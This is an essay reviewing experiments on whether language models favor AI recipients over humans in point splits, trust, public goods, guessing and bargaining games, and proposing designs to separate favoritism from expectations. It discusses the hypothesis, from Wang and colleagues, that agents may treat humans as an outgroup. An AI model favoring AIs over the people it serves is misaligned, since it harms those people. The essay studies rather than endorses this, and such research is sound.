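Bo and colleagues report the "LLM agent" check only for the trust ratings of older models, not for any of the bets. The most useful follow-up would repeat the bets with three labels, "a statistical formula", "an algorithm" and "an LLM agent", each paired with a human with an equally good record. If models bet on the formula as often as on the LLM agent, they would prefer mechanical prediction in general. If they bet on the LLM agent more often than on the formula, despite identical records, that would be much better evidence of favoritism toward AI.

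## How models divide resources between AI and human recipients

An allocation task, unlike a bet, can directly reveal whether a model favors AI, because the recipient gets whatever the model gives it. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this with a point-splitting task, in which agents favored their own group over another group of AI agents but not over a group of humans. If anything, this is evidence against pro-AI favoritism, but we can't tell from the design whether the agents were responding to the groups or to the word "human".

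### The minimal-group task

The task comes from social psychology. In 1970, Henri Tajfel sorted people into groups on arbitrary grounds and had them choose between members of their own group (the ingroup) and the other group (the outgroup). According to *Truth or Tribe* (2026), people favored their own group even when membership had no material consequences. Psychologists call such groups "minimal" because their members have little in common except a label.

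Wang and colleagues replaced the people with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the all-AI version, they randomly split the agents into two equal groups. In the human version, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, although no people took part.

In each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix. The agent received no points from its own choice and knew only which groups the recipients belonged to. Here are five of the 13 columns from one matrix:

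| Column | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top recipient | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Bottom recipient | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Column 7 is the fair choice. If the top recipient belongs to the agent's own group, column 1 is the choice most biased toward that group, because it gives the top recipient three times as many points as the other recipient.

Wang and colleagues used three matrices that differ in how much one recipient loses when the other gains. In the *equal-penalty* matrix above, an extra point for one recipient means one point fewer for the other. In the *double-penalty* matrix, 2 extra points usually mean 4 fewer for the other recipient, and in the *half-penalty* matrix, 4 extra points usually mean 2 fewer.

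In the half-penalty matrix, the fair column takes 2 points from each recipient, for a total of −4, while column 1 gives one recipient 19 points and takes 14 from the other, for a total of 5. Column 13 swaps these two amounts. An agent that cared only about the total would therefore choose column 1 or column 13, and might use the group label just to decide between them. In the double-penalty matrix, the fair column gives both recipients 0 and column 1 has a total of −9, so favoritism there is harder to explain as concern for the total.

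### The results

To measure bias, Wang and colleagues compared mixed pairs, with one recipient from each group, with pairs from a single group. The table shows the average column chosen, where lower numbers in mixed pairs mean more favoritism toward the agent's own group:

| Matrix | All-AI, mixed pair | All-AI, both from own group | Human version, mixed pair | Human version, both from own group |
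|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

In the all-AI version, the agents moved between 2.1 and 3.9 columns toward their own group. In the equal-penalty matrix, their average choice gave about 14.8 points to their own group and 9.2 to the other, a difference of 24 percent of the total. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, puts the figure for people at about 35 percent, though this matrix doesn't allow a difference of more than 50 percent.

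The double-penalty result shows that some agents were willing to take two points from the other group for each point their own group gained. An average of 4.67 is possible only if some choices were column 5 or lower. Compared with column 6, column 5 gives the agent's own group 2 more points and the other group 4 fewer. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two groups' points would choose column 5 over column 6 only if it gave its own group at least twice as much weight as the other.

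In the human version, the shift was never more than 0.2 columns, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between mixed and single-group pairs. The average equal-penalty choice gave about 12.3 points to the agent's own group and 11.7 to the humans. The margins of error on these shifts are roughly 0.4 to 0.9 columns, based on the published standard errors, so the agents could have had a slight bias against humans, but not one as large as their bias against other AI agents.

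When the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, the agents' choices moved in the opposite direction, so a preference for low column numbers alone doesn't explain them. Wang and colleagues also report that the bias could return when agents doubted that the other group was human.

### How much the group label explains

Other experiments suggest that the bias in the all-AI version depends on the model and the task. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had 18 models divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another, with arbitrary group names such as "Blue" and "Gold". The models could only give the points away in one version, as in Wang's task, but could also keep some in the other.

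Chen measured how many more points each model gave to its own group because of the label. In the twelve models with the largest label effects when giving didn't reduce their own points, the effect fell by 2 to 7 points when they could keep points for themselves. For GPT-4o mini, which Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.72 to 1.53 points.

Part of the effect may come from telling a model that it has nothing at stake. Chen's prompt for the free version included the sentence "you receive nothing either way". Deleting that sentence reduced one model's all-or-nothing splits from more than half of its choices to a quarter. Wang's prompt also told agents that they would receive no points in the trial.

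The newest models in Chen's experiment, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly regardless of label when giving required no sacrifice. A repeat of Wang's experiment with these models might therefore find no bias in either version, and so none for the human label to remove.

Chen also found that models copy the behavior they observe. After reading an invented ten-round history in which each group favored itself, Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. When the history showed its own group favoring the other, Astra gave the other group 6.7 points more. Sonnet 5.5 responded similarly, while Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but mostly not favoritism toward its own.

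Wang's agents kept notes from earlier trials. In the all-AI version, their choices became more biased over time, while in the human version the differences between pairs shrank. An agent that slightly favored its own group at the start could have read about its own choices and copied them. In Chen's experiment, a history containing only the model's own past favoritism made GPT-4o mini favor its group by 4.5 points. Wang's averages may therefore overstate how much the label affects an agent's first decision.

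Chen's experiment didn't compare recipients described as AI with recipients described as human, so it doesn't show whether models would copy AIs that favor AIs over people. But it makes favoritism look less like a fixed loyalty.

### Whether the agents treated humans as an outgroup

Wang and colleagues think that the agents learned a group bias from human text, and that a norm about treating humans well holds this bias back only while an agent believes it is dealing with a human. They conclude that agents may come to see other AIs as the ingroup and humans as the outgroup.

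The researchers assigned the humans to the outgroup, but the agents treated them about as well as their own group, and better than they treated an outgroup of AIs. The bias returned when the agents doubted that the other party was human, but this doesn't change the finding much. An agent that no longer believes the other party is human may think it is dealing with another AI, as in the all-AI version. That mistake could harm a real person, but the agent wouldn't be favoring AIs over people it believed to be human.

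The published prompts describe each agent as a student at a boarding school, with a name, age, interests and personality traits, and never call it an AI. In one published example, an agent said it chose column 1 to support "my classmate in Group A". The all-AI version may therefore show how GPT-4o mini predicts schoolchildren would divide points, rather than how it treats other AIs.

Besides identifying the recipient's species, the word "human" may also have suggested that real people would gain or lose from the choice, or triggered caution that the model learned in training. The task prompt had a slot for each recipient's "Group/Role". If that slot contained "human" instead of a group letter for the human recipients, the contrast between Group A and Group B that normally produces the bias would have been weaker.

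The basic problem is that the human label was applied only to members of the other group. No agent chose between an AI and a human who were both in its own group, or had a human teammate and an AI opponent.

### A design that crosses group with identity

Separating favoritism toward an agent's own group from favoritism toward AIs requires both groups to contain AIs and humans. Let $G$ be the number of columns by which an agent's choice moves toward a member of its own group, and $A$ the number by which it moves toward an AI. If the two effects add up, an agent choosing between an AI in its own group and a human in the other moves by $G+A$. Wang and colleagues measured $G$ in the all-AI version and $G+A$ in the human version, but never $A$ by itself.

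In the equal-penalty matrix, $G$ was 2.67 and $G+A$ was close to zero, which would make $A$ about −2.67, a preference for humans. But the agents may instead have followed a rule of splitting evenly whenever a human was involved. The table shows what each explanation predicts, along with an invented case in which agents favor AIs by one column. Positive numbers are shifts toward the first recipient:

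| Recipients | Preference for humans | Even split if a human is involved | Preference for AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-group AI, other-group AI | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Own-group AI, other-group human | 0 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Own-group AI, own-group human | −2.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Own-group human, other-group AI | 5.34 | 0 | 1.67 |

Wang and colleagues tested only the conditions in the first two rows. Their results don't match the predictions in the last column, so a simple preference for AIs looks unlikely. But the first two explanations predict the same results in those rows, so distinguishing between them requires results from the other two rows.

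The even-split rule seems somewhat more likely. A preference for humans would have to cancel out the group bias almost exactly in all three matrices, where the group bias ranged from 2.1 to 3.9 columns. Splitting evenly would give zero each time. The even-split rule could also hide a preference for AIs, which would appear only when the model doesn't apply the rule.

The experiment should also vary how the prompt describes the allocator. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly gave agents the wrong model-family label to separate the effect of the label from that of the actual model. Here, the same model could allocate points once as "an AI agent", once as "a student" and once with no description. If it favored AI recipients only when the prompt called it an AI, that would be evidence of ingroup favoritism based on being AI. Favoritism toward AI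 recipients in all three conditions would need another explanation.

Another useful control would be a recipient that is neither human nor AI, such as a company. If models gave similar amounts to AIs and companies but more to humans, the difference would reflect favoritism toward humans rather than bias against AI.

Refusals could bias even this design. In Bose's minimal-group task, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused to allocate points in 10 to 24 percent of trials when it had no persona, and in less than 5 percent when it had a one-sentence personality description. Detailed personas like Wang's students may therefore make models less likely to refuse. Removing them would make the allocator's identity clearer, but if a model then refused more often when one recipient was human, its remaining choices would no longer be a fair comparison. Researchers would have to report refusals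 for each type of recipient pair.

### Earlier dictator games

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In 2023, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich had AI agents play dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The most generous agent shared with other AIs at about the same rate as people share with each other, but gave substantially less to the experimenter and the charity.

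This is limited evidence of favoritism toward AI recipients. The difference comes from a single agent, which was several generations behind current models, and the recipients differed in more than whether they were AI. The experimenter ran the game and supplied the money, so giving them less may seem reasonable. The charity was an organization, and because it was anonymous, the allocator had no reason to think a donation would do much good.

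Of the recipients, the AI most resembled the other player in a standard dictator game. Models may have learned from accounts of human experiments that players usually share something with each other, and applied that pattern to the AI but not to the experimenter or the charity. There was no comparison with an anonymous human player in the same position as the AI.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight newer models to divide a sum of money between itself and "a participant", using ten wordings of the request and repeating each ten times. Most models typically split the money evenly, which is more generous than people usually are. When the split was uneven, the participant usually got more than half, although a small Qwen model was more inclined to keep money for itself.

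Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) also found that most models favor equal splits in dictator-style games, and estimated that the models are more averse to inequality than people typically are in experiments. This is another reason to interpret Wang's human version cautiously, since a model that strongly tends to split equally can treat an AI and a human alike without any view about their relative importance.

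How much models give depends partly on the prompt. In the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, the long system prompts used for DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". So a difference between gifts to "another AI agent" and "an anonymous charity" could also come partly from the wording. To show favoritism, a test would need to describe each recipient in several ways and find a larger gap between AIs and humans than among descriptions of the same recipient.

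### Money, computing time and donations

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had models divide money, computing time or donations between AI interests and human needs. The donation experiment that Trabelsi and colleagues cite comes fairly close, but it doesn't show whether models would direct money to AIs at people's expense.

Computing time would be a good resource for such a test because both AIs and people can use it. The main difficulty is deciding who benefits. An AI agent that asks for 100 hours of server time is usually working for somebody, so a model that grants the request may be helping the agent's user. The experiment would need to compare an agent requesting time for a person's work, an agent requesting time only to keep itself running, and a person making the request directly.

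Favoritism is harder to identify in donations. Suppose a model gives 10 percent of a budget to a charity for the welfare of AI systems and the rest to malaria prevention. Someone who thinks AIs can't be harmed would call the 10 percent favoritism, while someone who thinks they might suffer could call it too little. The split would also depend on the model's estimate of each charity's effectiveness. Swapping the beneficiaries while keeping the descriptions of need and effectiveness the same would remove some of the differences between the charities, but people would still disagree about whether AIs can be harmed.

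Varying the exchange rate between recipients, as Wang's matrices do, would at least show how much weight a model puts on each side. Suppose a person loses half an hour, one hour or two hours for each extra hour an AI receives, and the prompt states that both would benefit equally from an hour. A model that gives the AI time when the person loses half an hour, but refuses at the other two rates, values an hour for the AI at least half as much as an hour for the person, but not more than equally. A model that still gives the AI time when the person loses more than an hour for each hour the AI receives puts more weight on the AI.

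## How models play against partners described as AI or human

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, found that most language models sent less money to an LLM than to a person in the trust game. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), AI players offered fewer points to opponents labeled as AI than to human ones. Neither result looks like pro-AI favoritism, but they don't prove a preference for humans either, because how much a player gives also depends on what it expects its partner to return or accept.

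### The trust game

Xie and colleagues used the standard trust game, in which the amount sent triples, and gave the investor $10. The investors were GPT-4, four older OpenAI models, and open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Each model played as 53 invented people.

In the original prompt, the partner was "another player". Xie and colleagues then described the partner as either an LLM or a real person and measured the change in the average amount sent. Their main example is Vicuna-33b, which sent $0.40 more to the person than to "another player" and $0.84 less to the LLM, a gap of $1.24. Other descriptions also affected the amount sent. GPT-4, for example, sent $0.76 more to a "female player" than to a "male player".

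Expected repayment seems to have had a fairly small influence on these models in general, which weakens the obvious explanation that they expected an LLM to return less. Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator version of the game, in which the amount still tripled but the partner couldn't return anything. People sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and only $3.6 in the dictator game, so much of what they sent was in the hope of repayment. GPT-4's average fell only from $6.9 to $6.3, and Vicuna-33b's amounts in the two games did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). The label may therefore have affected how much Vicuna sent through something other than expected repayment. The researchers varied the label only in the trust game, and running the dictator game with both labels would have helped test this.

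The prompts also make the result hard to apply to favoritism. Each model had to "completely forget that you are an ai model" and act as a human, such as a 35-year-old teacher in Sydney. The result may therefore reflect the model's prediction of how a teacher would treat an LLM, so it can't show whether a model favors AIs because it is an AI itself.

The two versions also differed in wording other than the label. The human version kept the original description of the game and added "The other player is a real person" to the persona. The LLM version used a rewritten description, called the partner a "complicated LLM" and referred to it as "it". Players might send less to the LLM because "complicated" suggests it is unpredictable, or more to the human because "real person" makes the money seem real.

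The personas probably also affected how much GPT-4 sent. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared their own trust games with those of Xie and colleagues, where GPT-4 sent a median of 70 percent of its money with the 53 personas. In Ou and colleagues' games, ChatGPT-4 sent about as much when told to be unselfish, and much less without a persona.

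### A follow-up with newer models

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closest to a replication. They adapted the same game for two newer open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and described the partner as a person, a regular user of an AI assistant, or an AI agent. In a separate call, they also asked the models how much they expected back if they sent the full $10. However, they designed the experiment to compare differently trained copies of a model, so it doesn't settle whether newer models still send less to AIs.

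Kumar and colleagues trained the copies on invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads. In one set, people mostly used AI assistants to help others, and in another, mostly to exploit others. I'll call the resulting models the prosocial and antisocial copies.

These documents created a large label effect. When the partner had returned money generously in ten recorded exchanges, the antisocial copy of Qwen sent $7.3 to a person but only $3.7 to an AI-assistant user with the same record. The prosocial copy sent about $8.6 to both. Training text about a group can therefore change how a model treats members of that group, even when the model has no stake in it. Text about reliable or unreliable AI agents could presumably change how a model treats AI partners.

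The differences in how much the copies sent did not match the differences in how much they expected back. The two copies of Qwen expected nearly the same return from the AI-assistant user, about $15 back if they sent the full $10, but one sent more than twice as much as the other. The prosocial copy of OLMo sent $3.4 to an unfamiliar person and the antisocial copy sent $1.1, although the antisocial copy expected slightly more back ($13.2 against $12.6). A selfish, risk-neutral player with either forecast would send the full $10.

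This makes trust games harder to interpret. If a model sends less to an AI than to a person, we can't assume it predicts a smaller return from the AI. Even if its stated forecast is lower for the AI, that forecast may not be why it sent less.

### Public goods games against the model's own name

*The AI in the Mirror* tested a different kind of label, the model's own name. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they received 10 points, and each point they contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points and the partner gained 0.8.

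GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3-235B. In one condition, the prompt described the partner as another AI agent. In the other, it named the model itself as the partner, so GPT-4o was told it would play GPT-4o although it was still playing Claude. The researchers also told each model to prioritize collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. Each pairing of models played 100 games for every combination of instructions in each condition, for a total of 3,600 games.

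They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. This time they didn't ask the models for their reasoning or remind them every round whom they were playing. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt used its own name, averaged over the partner's three possible instructions:

| Model | Collective, first study | Neutral, first study | Selfish, first study | Collective, second study | Neutral, second study | Selfish, second study |
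|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first study, all the models except Llama contributed less under their own name when given the collective instruction and more when given the selfish one. The researchers describe the differences in the second study as slightly less pronounced, but the increases under the selfish instruction had essentially disappeared. The second study changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

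The increases in the first study could occur without any generosity toward a copy. A selfish player that expects its copy to contribute the same amount should contribute everything, because each player ends up with 16 points if both contribute everything and only 10 if both contribute nothing. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned that both players were AIs with similar abilities. It's less clear why the collective instruction had the opposite effect, though the researchers suggest that the models may have been wary of defection.

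In a third study, four actual copies of the same model played together, with 50 games per instruction and condition. With the collective instruction, a Qwen3 model contributed more, rather than less, in the first five rounds when its partners were described by its own name. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more with the same instruction, while GPT-4o showed no significant differences. So describing partners by a model's own name doesn't consistently make it more or less cooperative.

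#### Whether the models recognized themselves

The prompts named the partner, for example as GPT-4o, but did not say that it was a copy of the model playing. A model could infer this only if it could identify its own name. The experiment had no condition in which the prompt named a different model, such as Claude when GPT-4o was playing, so the models may have reacted to a named partner rather than to themselves.

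Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have misread its prompts at times. In 35 rounds of the games that used its own name, its reasoning mentioned a "human", often because it mistook the repeated rules for a message from one. The second study's prompts also described a game "against" another AI but "with" the named model, which sounds friendlier.

None of the three studies included a human partner, and the researchers suggest adding one in future work. The partner was an AI in both conditions, so the results concern self-recognition, not a preference for AI over people. A model could contribute 4 points more when its partner has its own name and still contribute the most when its partner is human.

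### Guessing two thirds of the average

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each model played 50 times against opponents described as "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you", for 4,200 trials in total.

Each step of reasoning about the other players lowers the best guess by a third, starting from 50, the average of random guesses. After $k$ steps, the guess is

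$$50\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which gives about 33, 22 and 15 for the first three steps and approaches 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone guesses it, nobody can do better by changing their guess.

Here are the median guesses of seven of the models:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
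| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4o's guesses of 22 against humans and 15 against AIs make sense if it expects humans to average about 33, which takes one step of reasoning, and AIs to average about 22, which takes two. GPT-5's guess of zero makes sense if it expects AIs to repeat the reasoning until they reach zero.

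A lower guess gives the other players no points, so the weight $w$ on another party's payoff doesn't affect the model's guess. The gap between the first two columns therefore measures the model's beliefs about how well AIs and humans reason, not the weight it puts on their payoffs.

#### Whether the belief is accurate

The models' guesses against humans were quite good. In Jackson and colleagues' data, people guessed 32.2 on average, so the winning number would have been about 21.5. So a model that guesses 20 or 22 against humans is making an accurate forecast, at least for the university students who make up most of that data. That holds even if, as Kim argues, models have a strong prior that humans are worse at strategic reasoning and might therefore discount human input.

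The 28 models' mean guesses against other AIs average 8.6, which would make the winning number about 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's guess of 9 would have beaten GPT-5's 0 against those guesses. Models that guess zero would then be overestimating other AIs, which is the closest any of these games comes to a pro-AI error.

However, this depends on which AIs the prompt refers to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Claude models raise the average a lot. If we count only the 21 models that clearly guessed lower against AIs, the average is 4.9 and the winning number is about 3.3, so zero would beat 9. Zero may therefore be a good guess for a model that takes "other AI models" to mean its most capable contemporaries.

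#### Whether the guesses show self-awareness

Kim concludes that 21 of the 28 models are self-aware, by which he means that they adjust their strategy to the type of opponent. He makes no claim about consciousness. A model can meet this definition without distinguishing itself from other AIs. Twelve of the 21 had a median guess of zero against both "other AI models" and "AI models like you", and qualified because they guessed higher against humans.

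A model could do that without representing itself, just by associating AI with game theory and humans with mistakes. People also guess lower against LLMs than against other people, according to an experiment cited in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), so a player doesn't have to recognize itself as an AI to behave this way.

The difference between the two AI conditions is better evidence of self-awareness than the difference between the human and AI conditions, but it is much smaller. Averaged across the 21 models, the median guess was 15.64 points lower against other AIs than against humans, and only another 1.15 points lower against AIs "like you". Still, 20 of the 21 models had a lower mean guess against AIs "like you" than against other AIs.

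Kim takes this to mean that models rank themselves above other AIs. I think a simpler explanation is that "like you" implies the opponents are similar to the model. A model that has worked out that the answer is zero would then expect its opponents to work it out too. This requires the model to use its own reasoning as a guide to theirs, which one could call a minimal kind of self-modeling, but not to consider itself more rational than AIs in general.

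Kim's classification also depends on small differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash had median guesses of 16 against humans, 10 against other AIs and 10.5 against AIs like itself. It clearly distinguished humans from AIs, but it doesn't count as self-aware because the last number is half a point too high. The exact wording of the prompts is also unclear. Kim's methods section gives it as "other AI models" and "AI models like you", while his results section describes the opponents as "advanced" AI models, a word that could lower guesses by itself.

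Testing two more kinds of opponent would help separate these explanations. If models also guessed zero against "professional game theorists", their guesses would reflect how skilled they expect their opponents to be, not whether those opponents are AIs. If GPT-5 guessed the same against "AI models like Gemini" as against "AI models like you", there would be little reason to think that "like you" makes it reason about itself.

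### Bargaining with labeled opponents

Bargaining differs from the guessing game in that a better offer does benefit the opponent. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, human and AI players made offers to two opponents over ten rounds. When one opponent had a human label and the other an AI label, the average opening offers were:

| Proposer | Offer to human-labeled opponent | Offer to AI-labeled opponent | Gap |
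|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.333 | 2.386 | 0.947 |
| AI | 3.233 | 2.583 | 0.650 |

The AI players offered about 20 percent less to opponents labeled as AI than to those labeled as human. The human players also offered less to opponents labeled as AI, and their gap was larger. Across all proposers in mixed groups, a statistical model estimated that opponents labeled as human were offered 0.728 points more (95 percent confidence interval 0.609 to 0.847).

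A selfish proposer would offer each opponent the least it expects that opponent to accept. If AI players expect other AIs to settle for less, they may offer them less without favoring them less. Similarly, a higher offer may reflect an expectation that the opponent would reject a lower one, rather than favoritism.

With human and AI proposers combined, the gap was 0.80 points when the two opponents had different labels, but only 0.49 between groups with two human-labeled opponents and groups with two AI-labeled ones. If proposers simply believed that AIs accept less, we might expect similar gaps in both cases. The larger gap could mean that some proposers prefer humans when they can compare the two directly, or that they concentrate on winning over the opponent they expect to be more demanding.

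Second, there was little evidence that the gap changed over the ten rounds (p = 0.380). A mistaken belief about what AIs accept should weaken as proposers see their offers accepted or rejected. The lack of a clear change suggests either that the belief was accurate or that something else lowered the offers. Either way, the models showed no sign of favoring AI partners.

### Games without a human-labeled partner

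Many experiments measure how cooperatively language models play against each other. These experiments can't show favoritism unless the same models also play against partners described as human. A model that cooperates with AIs 70 percent of the time might cooperate with humans 90 percent or 40 percent of the time, and only the 40 percent rate could indicate a pro-AI preference.

Ou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games against themselves, up to 30 games in a single request, and compared the results with those of human players. This shows whether a model plays like a human, but not whether it would change its play if its partner were human.

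*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports 51,906 trials of 38 games in which 25 models played against each other and against fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample prompt describes the opponent only as "another player", so Claude's high rate doesn't mean that it favors other AIs.

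Affonso's results are still useful for designing tests of favoritism because they show how quickly models change. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The trust-game results for GPT-4 and Vicuna are therefore weak evidence of how current models treat AI partners.

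Describing an opponent as an AI also cannot make a model much less cooperative if it hardly ever cooperates anyway, as is the case with GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds but never in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A test that used only the final round would probably show no difference in how it treats humans and AIs, even if there were one in earlier rounds.

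It's also unclear whom a model takes "another player" to be. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experiment with coordination games, sorted models' written answers by the opponent they mentioned. The categories included a human who might be using an AI, a player who is certainly an AI, and a copy of the model itself. If Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that it was playing against a human, its 71.5 percent would describe how it treats humans. Sorting the written answers would reveal this assumption only when a model mentions its opponent, so it would be more reliable to run the same games twice, once with "another player, who is a human" and once with "another player, who is an AI".

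## How to separate favoritism from expectations about a partner

In the trust game, a model may send more money to an AI than to a person because it expects the AI to return more, or because it puts more weight on the AI's payoff. The amount sent can't distinguish these explanations, because a modest increase in either the expected return or that weight can turn sending from a loss into a gain.

Suppose the sender expects to get back a share $r$ of the tripled money and values each dollar the partner keeps as much as $w$ dollars of its own. Sending one dollar costs the sender that dollar, brings back $3r$ and leaves the partner with $3(1-r)$, so the sender's gain per dollar is

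$$-1+3r+3w(1-r)$$

Here $w$ is relative to the sender's own dollar, so a $w$ of 0.15 corresponds to 0.13 in the earlier formula, where the two weights add up to 1. Consider three senders:

| Sender | $r$ | $w$ | Gain per dollar sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, expects little back | 0.25 | 0 | −$0.25 |
| Selfish, expects more back | 0.40 | 0 | +$0.20 |
| Cares somewhat, expects little back | 0.25 | 0.15 | +$0.09 |

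The first sender keeps all its money, while the other two send everything. If a model keeps its $10 when the partner is a person but sends it when the partner is an AI, it may have moved from the first row to either of the others. Only the move to the third row would mean that it puts more weight on the AI's interests.

The formula is a simplification. It predicts that everyone sends all or nothing, but when 32 people played the game with $10 each in Cox's *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (2004), 13 sent everything, 6 sent nothing and 13 sent something in between. People may also care about risk or equality, which the formula leaves out.

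### Fixing what the partner returns

The most direct way to separate favoritism from expectations is to tell the model how much the partner will return, using the same rule whether the partner is labeled an AI or a human. The expected return then no longer depends on the label.

The choice of rule matters. If both partners return 40 percent, even a selfish sender gains 20 cents per dollar, so a model might send everything to both and reveal nothing about its preferences. The return has to be below one third, so that sending is a loss unless the sender cares about the partner. Setting the gain to zero gives the weight at which a sender breaks even:

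$$w=\frac{1-3r}{3(1-r)}$$

| Disclosed return | Sender gains if $w$ is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.05 |

Suppose a model starts sending money to an AI when the return reaches 20 percent, but to a person only when it reaches 30 percent. Its weight on the AI is then between 0.17 and 0.26, and its weight on the person between 0.05 and 0.11. If the model believed the rule, its expectations about the partner couldn't explain that difference.

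A model might more readily believe that a program follows a fixed rule than that a person does. Letting a random device decide the return avoids this problem. Kumar and colleagues used such a device in their trust games, and the other participant kept whatever the device didn't return. After seeing ten exchanges with little returned, the antisocial copy of Qwen sent $0.08 when a person controlled the return but $7.19 when a device with the same record did.

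The two records showed the same amounts, so the copy must have responded to who or what had chosen them. It may have refused to reward a person who exploited others, or it may have expected the device to return more next time. In the first case, $w$ depends on how the partner has behaved, not only on the partner's type. A test for favoritism should therefore use the device for both labels and change only whether an AI or a person keeps the rest.

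### Asking for the forecast

Researchers can also ask the model to predict how much its partner will return, preferably in a separate conversation so that the prediction doesn't influence the choice. They can then put the predicted return into the formula and check whether that return accounts for the amount sent.

A sender's choice often doesn't fit the formula. The antisocial copy of Qwen sent only $3.7 to an AI-assistant user with a generous record, although it forecast an $r$ of about 0.5, at which a selfish sender gains 50 cents per dollar sent. Under the formula, holding money back makes sense only if $w$ is below −0.33, meaning the sender would give up money to make its partner poorer. It seems more likely that the copy avoided risk, or that its choice didn't depend on the forecast it gave when asked.

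An average forecast also doesn't show how uncertain the return is. A partner who always returns half and one who returns everything or nothing with equal probability have the same $r$, but a cautious sender would send more to the first. Asking for the whole range of expected outcomes would reveal this difference.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. Each student also predicted the others' guesses by distributing 17 tokens, one for each other participant in the session, across 20 ranges of numbers. In the two-player version, only 17 of the 72 students made guesses that were plausibly consistent with their own predictions, so people's stated forecasts can be a poor guide to their choices.

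### Removing the possibility of repayment

Cox separated trust from generosity by comparing the trust game with the kind of dictator game that Xie and colleagues used, in which the gift triples but the recipient can't return anything. People sent an average of $2.34 (about 39 percent) less in the dictator game. Cox attributes this difference to trust, which he defines in terms of beliefs about how another person will behave.

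Most of the money therefore didn't depend on the hope of repayment. In the dictator game, 19 of the 30 people sent something. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that different people played the two games. Researchers can have the same language model play both.

To test for favoritism, researchers can run both the trust game and the dictator game with the partner labeled as an AI or as a person. If a model sends $2 more to an AI than to a person in the trust game but gives both the same amount in the dictator game, where the recipient can't send money back, it probably expects more back from the AI. If the AI also receives $2 more in the dictator game, expected repayment can't be the reason for that difference.

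However, the dictator game can miss a small difference in $w$. With no repayment, the gain per dollar sent is $-1+3w$, which is positive only if $w$ is above one third. The third sender in the first table, with a $w$ of 0.15, would give nothing in the dictator game but send everything in the trust game. Cox's comparison would count the whole transfer as trust, although the sender would have kept the money if it hadn't cared about the partner. Multiplying gifts by 10 instead of 3 would detect any weight above 0.10.

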